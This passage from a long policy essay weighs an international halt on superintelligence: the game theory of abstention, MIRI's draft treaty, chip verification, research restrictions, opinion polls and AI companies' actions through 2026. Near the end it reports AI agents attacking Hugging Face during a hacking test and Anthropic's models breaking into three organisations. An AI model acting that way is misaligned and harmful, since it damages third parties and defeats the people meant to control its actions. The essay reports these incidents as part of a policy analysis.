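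*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* comes closer to lasting abstention, because in its model nothing happens if neither side builds. Each side measures winning, losing and catastrophe against the world as it is. If catastrophe is *k* times as bad as victory is good, joint abstention is stable once the chance that the winner loses control is above

1 / (1 + *k*).

If catastrophe is only as bad as victory is good, the risk has to be above 50 percent, which is roughly the figure Ash demands. If catastrophe is nine times as bad, 10 percent is enough, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 percent is. How bad losing would be doesn't appear in the formula, because nobody loses if nobody builds. A state terrified of defeat will need more reassurance that its rival is abstaining, but once it knows that, it has no more reason to cheat than a less fearful state would.

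Permanent abstention also gives up the benefits of superintelligence. Suppose that in the worked case each government values a world without superintelligence at 0.5, halfway between winning and losing. A state that builds while the other abstains for good is now certain to be first, so it gets 0.85 − 0.15*C*. Joint abstention is then stable only if *C* is above about 2.3, compared with 1.5 for a temporary pause. If governments value a world without superintelligence at only 0.2, because they badly want the cures and growth that superintelligence could bring, the threshold rises to about 4.3. At 0.8, it falls to about 0.3.

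However large *C* is, neither state would now abstain alone. Its rival would still build superintelligence, with the same 15 percent chance of catastrophe, and the abstaining state would give up its own chance of winning. A permanent ban is therefore a trust game at best, and it requires more trust than a temporary pause. With *C* at 5 and a world without superintelligence valued at 0.5, a government should abstain only if it is at least 52 percent sure that its rival will too, compared with 15 percent for a pause.

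More countries would make this harder. If nine others could build superintelligence and each decided independently, a government would have to be about 93 percent sure that each one would hold back in order to be 52 percent sure that all nine would.

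## How a halt would be checked and enforced

In a trust game, governments need evidence that their rivals are holding back, and inspectors can provide it only if their methods work. Governments that want a halt might still fail to agree on one if nobody knows how to check it, so the political remedy could itself depend on solving a technical problem.

### The MIRI draft agreement

In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published one of the most detailed plans for a halt, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It sets out a treaty of 15 articles. The United States and China would lead it through an Executive Council on which each has a veto, and a technical body would coordinate inspections and adjust the limits.

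The draft limits training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The draft measures the computing power of a group of chips against that of the H100, an Nvidia AI chip.

| Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|
| Training new models | Nobody may use more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. |
| Retraining existing models | Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP. |
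| Existing chips | Within 120 days, each country registers every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and puts it in a monitored facility. |
| New chips | Inspectors track them from the factory. Factories that inspectors can't monitor stop making AI chips. |
| Research | Each country bans or monitors work that would bring superintelligence closer or make cheating easier. |
| Suspected sites | The host country admits inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. |
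| Violators | Members start with measures such as sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort they may use sabotage or military strikes. |
| Duration | Unlimited. A country may leave after 12 months' notice, during which it gives up or disables its large groups of chips. |

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they cap training compute instead and set the cap low to be safe. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about three times as much compute as the cap allows, and developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models over the cap. People could keep using those models, and the technical body could permit larger training runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

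The limit on chips follows from the limits on training. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, can reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴. A small company could therefore do small training runs on unregistered chips, but a banned run would be impractical. Owners of registered chips could keep running existing models on them, but would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors couldn't determine.

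The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it only when alignment researchers have a several-year record of solving the problems they set themselves, and when governments can prevent misuse.

### Why chips are the lever

Training a leading model takes computing power, data and good methods. Data and methods are easy to copy and hide, but computing power requires expensive chips that only a few companies can make. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and three companies make nearly all the fast memory that AI chips need. China's own supply chain is growing, but it also depends on large factories.

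Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that governments could track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored site. If tracking failed, governments could stop production altogether, since they would have only a handful of plants to close. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can currently build a secret factory for such chips, because it would have to be too large and complex.

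Large data centres are also hard to hide. One H100 uses about 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much electricity as a small city. The site needs power lines and cooling equipment that show up in satellite images.

This makes AI chips resemble fissile material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, so continuous inspection of an industry is possible. But the comparison holds better for some features than for others:

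| | Fissile material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors count | Weight and enrichment | Number and type |
| How much is dangerous | About 8 kilograms of plutonium, by the IAEA's working figure | Unknown, and less each year as methods improve |
| What gives it away | Radiation, and the plants that produce it | Heat and power use, but only while the chips run |
| Civilian use | Mainly reactor fuel, usually too weak for a bomb | AI services, often on the same chips that train new models |
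| How long a hidden stock lasts | Many decades | Usually a few years |

The civilian use of chips makes a halt especially hard to verify. Reactor fuel usually contains less than 5 percent uranium-235, while bomb designers want about 90 percent, so inspectors can distinguish the two by measuring the uranium. But they can't tell by looking at a chip whether its owner will use it to run an existing model for customers or to train a new one.

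Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest limiting communication between chips. Chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data than chips that only run one. Inspectors could let a group of 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but restrict the group's connection to everything else. The group could still serve customers but would be of little use in a large training run. This works only as long as training needs this much communication, which is one reason the MIRI draft would restrict research on training methods that spread the work across distant sites.

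### What inspectors could check now

Inspectors could start by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), such inspections are "currently deployable", although they take a lot of labour and don't provide continuous monitoring. Governments could also interview staff, reward whistleblowers and use their intelligence agencies. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues judge that these methods need relatively little preparation. How well they work depends on how many people are involved in a violation and how loyal those people are.

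Methods that would reveal what the chips are doing are much less mature. Baker and colleagues describe three: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. They found a plausible way to overcome every obstacle they identified, but they expect governments could evade all three methods until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart think most of the techniques they reviewed need years of development, though they estimate that engineers could design and test one type of monitoring device in under two years and fit it to existing chips.

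Later work is still at an early stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes AI verification as a recently emerged field and proposes monitoring the link between a data centre and the outside world. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) tries to check what a chip is doing from the electric current it draws, using measurements from a single type of Nvidia chip. Those measurements are far from showing that inspectors could catch a government that runs thousands of chips and knows what is being measured.

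Methods for checking where chips are may mature sooner, because the United States wants them for its export controls. One method measures how long a chip takes to respond to a trusted server. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick response shows the chip is near the server. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes this method as novel and remote video inspection as relatively established.

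Governments could start a halt without waiting for these inventions. Inspectors could have the power cut at any known site and then watch to make sure it stays off. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on this fallback in judging that governments could already prevent violations at monitored sites. Better monitoring would mainly let people keep using chips that would otherwise have to stay off. That matters a great deal politically because governments will be reluctant to shut down AI services that many people and companies use.

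### Finding hidden data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to break down first at finding the chips, which inspectors must do before they can switch them off. Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for around 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The research organisation Epoch AI has located the data centres that house only about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. It has traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner.

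These figures somewhat overstate the problem, because Epoch was looking for large sites and used public sources. Governments could demand sales records, search buildings and question the technicians who install cooling systems. Scher and colleagues want governments to find every site with more than 10,000 H100s on the first day of the agreement, those with more than 1,000 by day 10 and those with more than 100 by day 100. They allow two years for the rest. But they admit that it is unclear how easily governments could find sites with 1,000 chips, and that finding sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. They estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

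How much damage a hidden site could do depends on the compute it needs. The draft gives the time that different numbers of H100s would take to reach the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. The same rates give the time for a training run a thousand times as large:

| Hidden H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 117 days | 320 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 3.2 years |
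| 100,000 | 3 hours | 117 days |

A hidden site with 1,000 chips could exceed the cap in less than two weeks. But if superintelligence takes 10²⁷ FLOP or more, that site poses little danger, and a site large enough to be dangerous would be hard to hide. Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence takes, and better methods will reduce the amount.

### How quickly better methods undermine the cap

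GPT-4, the model that OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, according to an estimate by Epoch AI. That is 20 times the cap. Suppose that algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in training methods and data, divides the compute needed for any given ability by *r* each year. An ability that once took *C* FLOP then comes within the cap after

log(*C* / 10²⁴) / log(*r*) years.

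| Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | GPT-4's abilities come within the cap after | Abilities that took 10²⁷ FLOP come within the cap after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 | 1.7 years | 3.9 years |
| 16 | 1.1 years | 2.5 years |
| 60 | 0.7 years | 1.7 years |

GPT-4 was not a dangerous model, and by 2024 DeepSeek-V3 had outperformed it on many tests with about a seventh of the compute. The danger is that similar gains in efficiency will let developers train more capable models without exceeding the compute cap.

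Researchers disagree widely about the rate. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had been falling by a factor of about 2.8 a year, which is close to the lowest figure in the table. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) includes a more direct estimate, based on models that matched earlier ones with less compute. Its results ran from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10, so factors of 16 and 60 are well within the range. But these results are based on little data, and the paper describes the method as quite unreliable.

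All these rates come from years in which companies were spending heavily on research and building ever larger models, and a halt would change both. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 may come from two innovations, the transformer (the design behind modern language models) and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Both save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. If that is right, much of the measured progress happened because developers kept scaling up, and progress would slow under a cap. The evidence depends partly on extrapolation, though, and it doesn't rule out new ideas that work well at small scale.

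### Why the draft restricts research

Scher and colleagues conclude that a cap on compute can't last unless governments also restrict research. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, then after three years a single H100 can do what once took 16, and eventually a home computer can do it too. Inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips. Scher and colleagues say monitoring people's own computers would be morally undesirable even if it were possible. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate they cite, the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A new approach to AI might need few specialised chips from the start.

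Checking what researchers are doing is much harder than counting chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible methods, including auditors stationed inside companies and sting operations to catch researchers willing to join a secret project. It cites a study by Peter Barnett of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of these innovations needed less computing power than eight H100s provide, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

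Two facts make the task easier. First, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to be sure of an idea need more chips, and inspectors are more likely to notice a larger experiment. Second, few people have the necessary skills. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be critical.

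Most people also obey the law, and investors avoid illegal projects. Scher guesses that a ban would cut effort to advance AI to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level. If effort fell to 10 percent and progress slowed in proportion, GPT-4's abilities would come within the cap in 27 years instead of 2.7, or in 7 years at the fastest rate in the table. Progress would probably slow less than that, because researchers tend to drop their least promising projects first.

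AI systems that can do research themselves would undermine this estimate. Scher expects them to be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. Such systems are easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers. Inspectors would then have to check what people are asking existing models to do, as well as whether anyone is training new ones. When Scher and colleagues wrote their draft, they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much, but they warned that monitoring might become impossible if governments waited too long.

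### The cost to liberty and science

The restrictions on research are the hardest part of the draft to reconcile with a free society. The draft would forbid people to fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Scher's list also includes government review of papers before publication, software that monitors employees' devices, and lie detectors, which scientists have not shown to be reliable for screening. He acknowledges that some of these methods may prove undesirable.

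Nuclear secrecy is a contested precedent for restricting AI research. American law treats some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the law violates freedom of speech. Restrictions on AI research would affect many more people, since about 70,000 attend the top AI conferences.

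Scher and colleagues hope to limit the damage by allowing research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, as long as it doesn't advance general abilities. That line would be hard to draw. In 2017, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the most important innovation in recent AI, and tested it mainly on translating between languages. A regulator who allowed translation research might well have approved it.

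Baker and colleagues support verification but warn that it could expose secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate power. One of their safeguards is to monitor only large-scale computing, which they define as the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. That would protect most scientists, but it would also miss the small experiments that produce many new methods. A government that wants the halt to last for decades therefore has a reason to monitor those experiments too, which would remove one of the main protections against abuse.

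Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that the present course threatens liberty more, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. This may persuade readers who expect superintelligence soon. To those who think it is far off, the agreement would definitely reduce freedom in order to prevent a loss that is only speculative.

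### States that refuse

A halt also has to deal with states that never join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. The draft's main incentive to join is that only members could buy AI chips or the machines that make them. This would be powerful because most countries can't make advanced chips themselves.

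If a state still tried to build superintelligence, members could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, calls a defensive military coalition "a key frame" for understanding it. The precedents the draft cites are mostly attempts to stop nuclear programmes, including the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025 and a computer virus that wrecked Iranian centrifuges. They show that states will use force to stop such programmes, but not that force reliably works, and sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons.

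The agreement would be weakest against the United States and China, the two countries leading it. An inspection of a suspected site needs both countries' consent, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Either could also block a formal finding that it had broken the rules. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members a stronger right to demand inspections at short notice, though no member has ever used it.

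The draft partly makes up for this by having each country run its own intelligence effort and station inspectors at the other's known sites. Each would probably treat a refusal as a sign of guilt. But if China or the United States discovered the other's secret project and sanctions failed, its remaining options would be to attack a nuclear power or resume the race. Monitoring devices could not remove that choice, but better evidence might make either country less likely to try to cheat or to attack the other by mistake.

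### Whether nuclear disarmament has the same gap

Nobody has a proven way to check complete nuclear disarmament either. The treaties between Washington and Moscow counted missiles, bombers and launchers, which are large enough for satellites and inspectors to find. No treaty has required states to dismantle their warheads under inspection. To verify that a warhead has been dismantled, inspectors would have to know that the sealed container being taken apart holds a real one, but the owner won't let them see the design.

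Scientists have worked on this problem for decades. Inspectors could compare the radiation from a sealed container with that from a warhead they know to be real, or check for features such as a minimum amount of plutonium. The equipment would show only whether the object passed. But each side would need to be sure that the other hadn't tampered with the equipment, as they would with devices that monitor AI chips. Governments have tested such methods but never relied on them in a disarmament treaty.

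Hidden weapons and material are a harder problem. A warhead fits in a truck and gives off little radiation detectable from a distance. Past plutonium production is also difficult to reconstruct. The US Department of Energy's accounts for 1944 to 2009 have a gap of about 2.4 tonnes between the plutonium that should exist and the amount it could measure. Most of this is probably waste and measurement error, but the full amount would be enough for 300 bombs by the IAEA's figure. A rival can hardly confirm that the United States has given everything up when the United States can't fully account for its own plutonium.

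Nuclear disarmament therefore needs something more than political will, but for the first few years of an AI halt, political will is almost all that is missing. Governments already know how to register large data centres, station inspectors in them, cut their power and track new chips. They can't guarantee finding every hidden site, but a small one probably couldn't produce superintelligence quickly unless methods had improved a great deal. Scher and colleagues consider their plan "technically sufficient to forestall the development of ASI if implemented today", but warn that advances in AI could weaken it. Their July 2026 version repeats the claim and the warning.

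A halt lasting several decades would need a way to verify compliance as well as political will. Nobody has shown how to detect small AI experiments reliably, even with intrusive surveillance, and nobody knows how little compute superintelligence might eventually need. Hidden nuclear warheads don't get much harder to find from year to year, but a halt to AI becomes harder to check as AI methods improve. Governments that want a halt therefore have good reason to start early and to fund research on verification before they need it.

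## What publics, researchers and AI employees say about a halt

Inspectors can only help governments that want a halt, and elected governments are more likely to want one if their voters do. Pollsters have asked Americans about this since 2023, and most respondents favour some restriction on advanced AI. But some never want anyone to build superintelligence, some want a halt until it is safe, and some only want AI companies to slow down, which isn't abstention.

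### Where the 64 percent comes from

Campaigners for a ban often cite a finding that 64 percent of Americans want no superintelligence until it is safe. It comes from Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults conducted for the Future of Life Institute between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI", which amounts to superintelligence, and read that supporters promise enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks. The 64 percent combines the 30 percent who said nobody should ever develop it with the 34 percent who said developers should do so only after "confirming it can be controlled and made safe". Another 16 percent accepted development under current conditions.

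Fewer than a third of Americans chose never building advanced AI. The 34 percent who want a moratorium would also support a halt now, but would presumably end it if researchers solved alignment.

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, goes much further in the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He apparently bases this on the institute's summary, *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025), which reports that 5 percent support fast, unregulated development. That counts everyone else, including undecided people, as opponents of the race.

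In May 2023 a Reuters/Ipsos poll asked 4,415 American adults whether AI poses risks to humanity, and 61 percent thought it did. Roussel and colleagues write that this corroborates the 64 percent, but someone can believe AI poses risks to humanity and still oppose a ban.

In September 2023, YouGov surveyed 1,118 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, and 63 percent said regulation should actively prevent superintelligence, as Vox reported in *AI that’s smarter than humans?*. In late September 2026, Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about AI that is "smarter than humans at nearly everything", and 58 percent opposed companies building it, as Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*. The questions differ too much to show a trend, but the results give no sign that opposition has surged since 2023.

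### The polls of September 2026

AI dominated the news in September 2026 after a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone, and the heads of several AI companies called for slower progress. Several polls followed within days.

Public First, a London polling firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September. Respondents chose between saying that AI is already good enough and developers should pause to reduce the risks, and saying that development should continue for the sake of significant benefits. According to Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 48 percent chose the pause, 31 percent chose to continue and 22 percent didn't know. Among people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024, 44 percent were for a pause and 40 percent against.

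Public First offered the same choice to more than 2,000 people in each of five other countries, Britain, Germany, France, Spain and Canada. A Ukrainian account of the results, *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), reports between 45.1 and 50.8 percent support for a pause across the six countries, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. A pause was the most popular answer in every country, but none had a clear majority for it. Some coverage overstated this result, including *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, in which the Romanian broadcaster Digi24 wrote that a majority of adults in these countries wanted to suspend development.

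Another firm, Data for Progress, did find a majority. It asked more than 1,300 likely American voters about a bill that would pause advanced AI development until regulators had set rules, and permanently ban superintelligence. *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, published by Common Dreams, reports that 68 percent supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it. Even among Republicans, 63 percent supported it.

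Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, later wrote in Townhall that a September poll had found a majority, including Trump voters, for "an immediate halt to superintelligence development". He doesn't name the pollster. The Data for Progress result is the nearest match, though it concerns a bill with several parts. Thayer also wrote that 63 percent believe AI could destroy humanity. This matches the Politico poll, in which 17 percent of Americans thought this almost certain, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent saw a moderate risk, for a total of 63 percent.

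YouGov also surveyed 2,051 American adults for CBS News between 16 and 18 September. Very few wanted to stop AI completely, and the most common preference was to slow it down (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026).

A lasting halt would also need China's participation, and none of these polls covers China. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 reported an Ipsos survey in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought that AI products do more good than harm, compared with 39 percent of Americans. Ipsos didn't ask about a halt, and people who like today's products might still oppose superintelligence. But it would be rash to assume that the Chinese public shares Western attitudes to AI, or that it would have as much influence on its government as Western publics have on theirs.

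### How the wording moves the result

The Data for Progress bill includes a permanent ban on superintelligence, and 68 percent supported it. Yet only 30 percent of Bryson Gillette's respondents in 2025 said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. The more likely explanation is that the earlier survey offered a conditional ban as an alternative, though Americans may also have become more worried between the two surveys. Many people who say yes to a permanent ban would probably be just as happy with one that ends when the technology is safe.

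Voters also had only to support or oppose the bill, while Politico's respondents had to choose between avoiding risks and gaining benefits. The difference in undecided answers also explains part of the gap. Among people who took a side, support rises to 73 percent for the bill and 61 percent for Politico's pause.

The mildest poll questions get the largest majorities. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 registered voters preferred a careful approach to AI and 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Someone who works at an AI company could easily choose the careful approach and still keep building AI.

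Questions about pace give more modest results. In February 2026, 63 percent of American adults told the Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly, 19 percent thought the pace about right and 2 percent too slow, according to *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In October, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) that 64 percent had said the same to the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. The two figures are close but not really comparable, because 16 percent of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure, while almost everyone in the later poll gave one of the three main answers.

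| What Americans chose or supported | Share | Pollster |
|---|---|---|
| A careful approach to AI, over rapid advancement | 80% | Fox News, December 2025 |
| A bill to pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence | 68% | Data for Progress, September 2026 |
| No superhuman AI, or none until it is safe | 64% | Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 |
| The view that AI is advancing too quickly | 63% | Pew, February 2026 |
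| A pause to reduce risks, over continuing for the benefits | 48% | Public First, September 2026 |
| No superhuman AI, ever | 30% | Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 |

Older polls varied in the same way. In an August 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 Americans, 72 percent wanted to slow AI development down and 8 percent wanted to speed it up, as Vox reported in *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* mentions a more detailed version of the question, in which 72 percent still wanted to slow down but 15 percent wanted to speed up. In the AIMS survey, 30 percent thought the pace of AI development was fine, 19 percent were uncertain and 2.5 percent thought it was too slow, which leaves only about half who thought it was too fast.

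People are less negative when asked about AI as a whole. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 49.5 percent of Americans disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of the benefits, and 35.6 percent agreed that, given those benefits, it would be irresponsible not to create it.

### Whether people would accept the costs

Voters who fear AI don't necessarily treat it as a priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent of all voters named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction likely but didn't name AI, and only about 2 percent thought it likely and did. People who expected extinction were therefore hardly more likely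 than other voters to name AI as a top issue. The poll came before the July attack on Hugging Face and the warnings of September, so AI may matter more to voters now.

The title's "don't care" is harsh. Some of these people may think they can do nothing about it, and others may have agreed with an alarming sentence without much thought. Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey gives a reason to be wary of such answers. When respondents were asked whether the potential extinction of humanity was a good or bad reason not to develop superhuman AI, 23 percent called it a bad one. Perhaps a few were indifferent to extinction, but many probably just meant that extinction is bad.

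Competition with China is the drawback of a halt that pollsters mention most. In 2023 YouGov tested five versions of the argument that it is better for America to have superintelligence than for China to, and most respondents rejected each one. In a 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. The Greek site topontiki.gr reports in *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο* (2026) that in several countries in the Politico poll, more people accepted than rejected falling behind if it meant developing AI more safely.

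These answers count against the idea that voters would insist on racing. However, nearly half of Trump voters in the Politico poll said the United States shouldn't fall behind even if staying ahead meant taking risks. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey, 59 percent called competition with other countries a good reason to develop superhuman AI, while 64 percent didn't want anyone to develop it under current conditions, so many respondents must have held both views.

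A real halt would have downsides that these poll questions hardly mention, such as the research bans and possible military strikes in MIRI's draft agreement. Someone who tells a pollster that AI development should pause hasn't agreed to those measures, and may be thinking of a pause of months rather than decades.

### What AI researchers think

The largest survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, gives only weak support for a slowdown. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues received answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, about 15 percent of those invited. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. But when asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future,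 about 35 percent chose a slower rate, 27 percent the current one and 38 percent a faster one.

Many researchers therefore saw a serious risk of catastrophe without thinking that slower progress would help. Some may have expected AI to prevent other disasters, or thought that a slowdown would benefit less careful developers. The survey is almost three years old and predates the first attacks on companies by AI agents acting on their own.

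Employees of AI companies have since spoken more bluntly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, says the risk from present models is low but puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June 2026, says many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. Common Dreams collected these remarks from people who had chosen to speak out, so they can't show what most employees think. They do show that a person can believe this and keep working on AI. One reason may be the view, expressed by Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, that no company or country can solve the problem alone.

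### The public statements

| Text | What it asks for | Who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter on giant AI experiments, March 2023 | A six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | More than 30,000 people, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk |
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | That the world treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war | Hundreds of researchers, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind |
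| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until two conditions are met | Hinton, Bengio, five Nobel laureates and many public figures |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Slower progress across the industry | More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies |

The Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute, comes closest to the remedy of not building. It calls for a ban until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The ban has no end date, so it would last forever if scientists never agreed. The signatories include Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Meghan Markle and an adviser to the Pope on AI, as Transformer reported in *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. The idea appeals to people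 who agree on little else, but most of them would lose nothing directly from a ban.

Employees of AI companies have more to lose, so *Pacing the Frontier* is stronger evidence of will in one respect. The number who signed is also large compared with the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the top companies, though some signatories may not be technical. The letter warns against AI systems that build their own successors without human involvement, but it calls for a slowdown rather than a halt, so an employee can sign it and continue building superintelligence at a slower pace. Similarly, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed the 2023 statement, which does not call for anyone to stop.

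### Whether people think a halt is possible

In Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey of Americans, 67 percent thought that superhuman AI would be developed and 23 percent thought that something would prevent it. The 23 percent includes people who expected technical obstacles, rather than government action, to prevent it. Since 64 percent opposed development under current conditions, at least 31 percent of the sample must have both opposed it and expected it.

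The people who knew most about what AI can already do were the most opposed to development and the most pessimistic. Among the highest scorers on a test of this knowledge, 72 percent opposed development under current conditions, but 77 percent expected superhuman AI to arrive. Among the lowest scorers, the figures were 49 percent and 54 percent.

The belief that a halt can't happen could discourage people from campaigning or voting for one. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who fears for his job, told the Associated Press that there isn't anything he can do to control AI and "it's going to evolve". Politicians who hear this from worried voters have little reason to take up the cause. The polls can't show how often this belief discourages people, because they don't follow the same people over time to see whether those who lose hope also stop acting.

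A year after predicting that nobody would ever stop AI's development, Hinton signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. He may have become more hopeful, or he may think that governments can stop superintelligence but not AI in general.

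## What governments and AI companies have done, 2023 to 2026

Governments and AI companies have had several chances since 2023 to slow down or stop. Their actions are better evidence about inevitability and racing than any forecast. If the racing assumption is true, no company should stop while its rivals continue. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both did so, but only partly and mostly for a few weeks.

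### The six-month pause that nobody took

The open letter of March 2023 asked every AI developer to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked governments to order a moratorium if the developers refused. No leading company stopped, and no government imposed a moratorium. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company that July. Anthropic released a new model the same month, and Google was already training its first Gemini models.

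In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei says a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of that year couldn't deceive people or attack computers to any serious extent, so studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two before they reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom prefers a late pause for the same reason. But the letter also called for time to develop better rules, and officials can draft a law or plan inspections before a dangerous model exists.

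In September 2023, as the six months ran out, Anthropic instead published a policy promising to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026, it released a new version that removed this pledge and adopted the racing assumption. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

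Anthropic also promised to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentary by a software developer, argues that Anthropic will never have to keep this promise because at least one rival will never slow down.

### The stops of 2026

AI companies first halted some of their work in response to accidents. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then halted some of its training, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. A month later, its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) listed what it had stopped.

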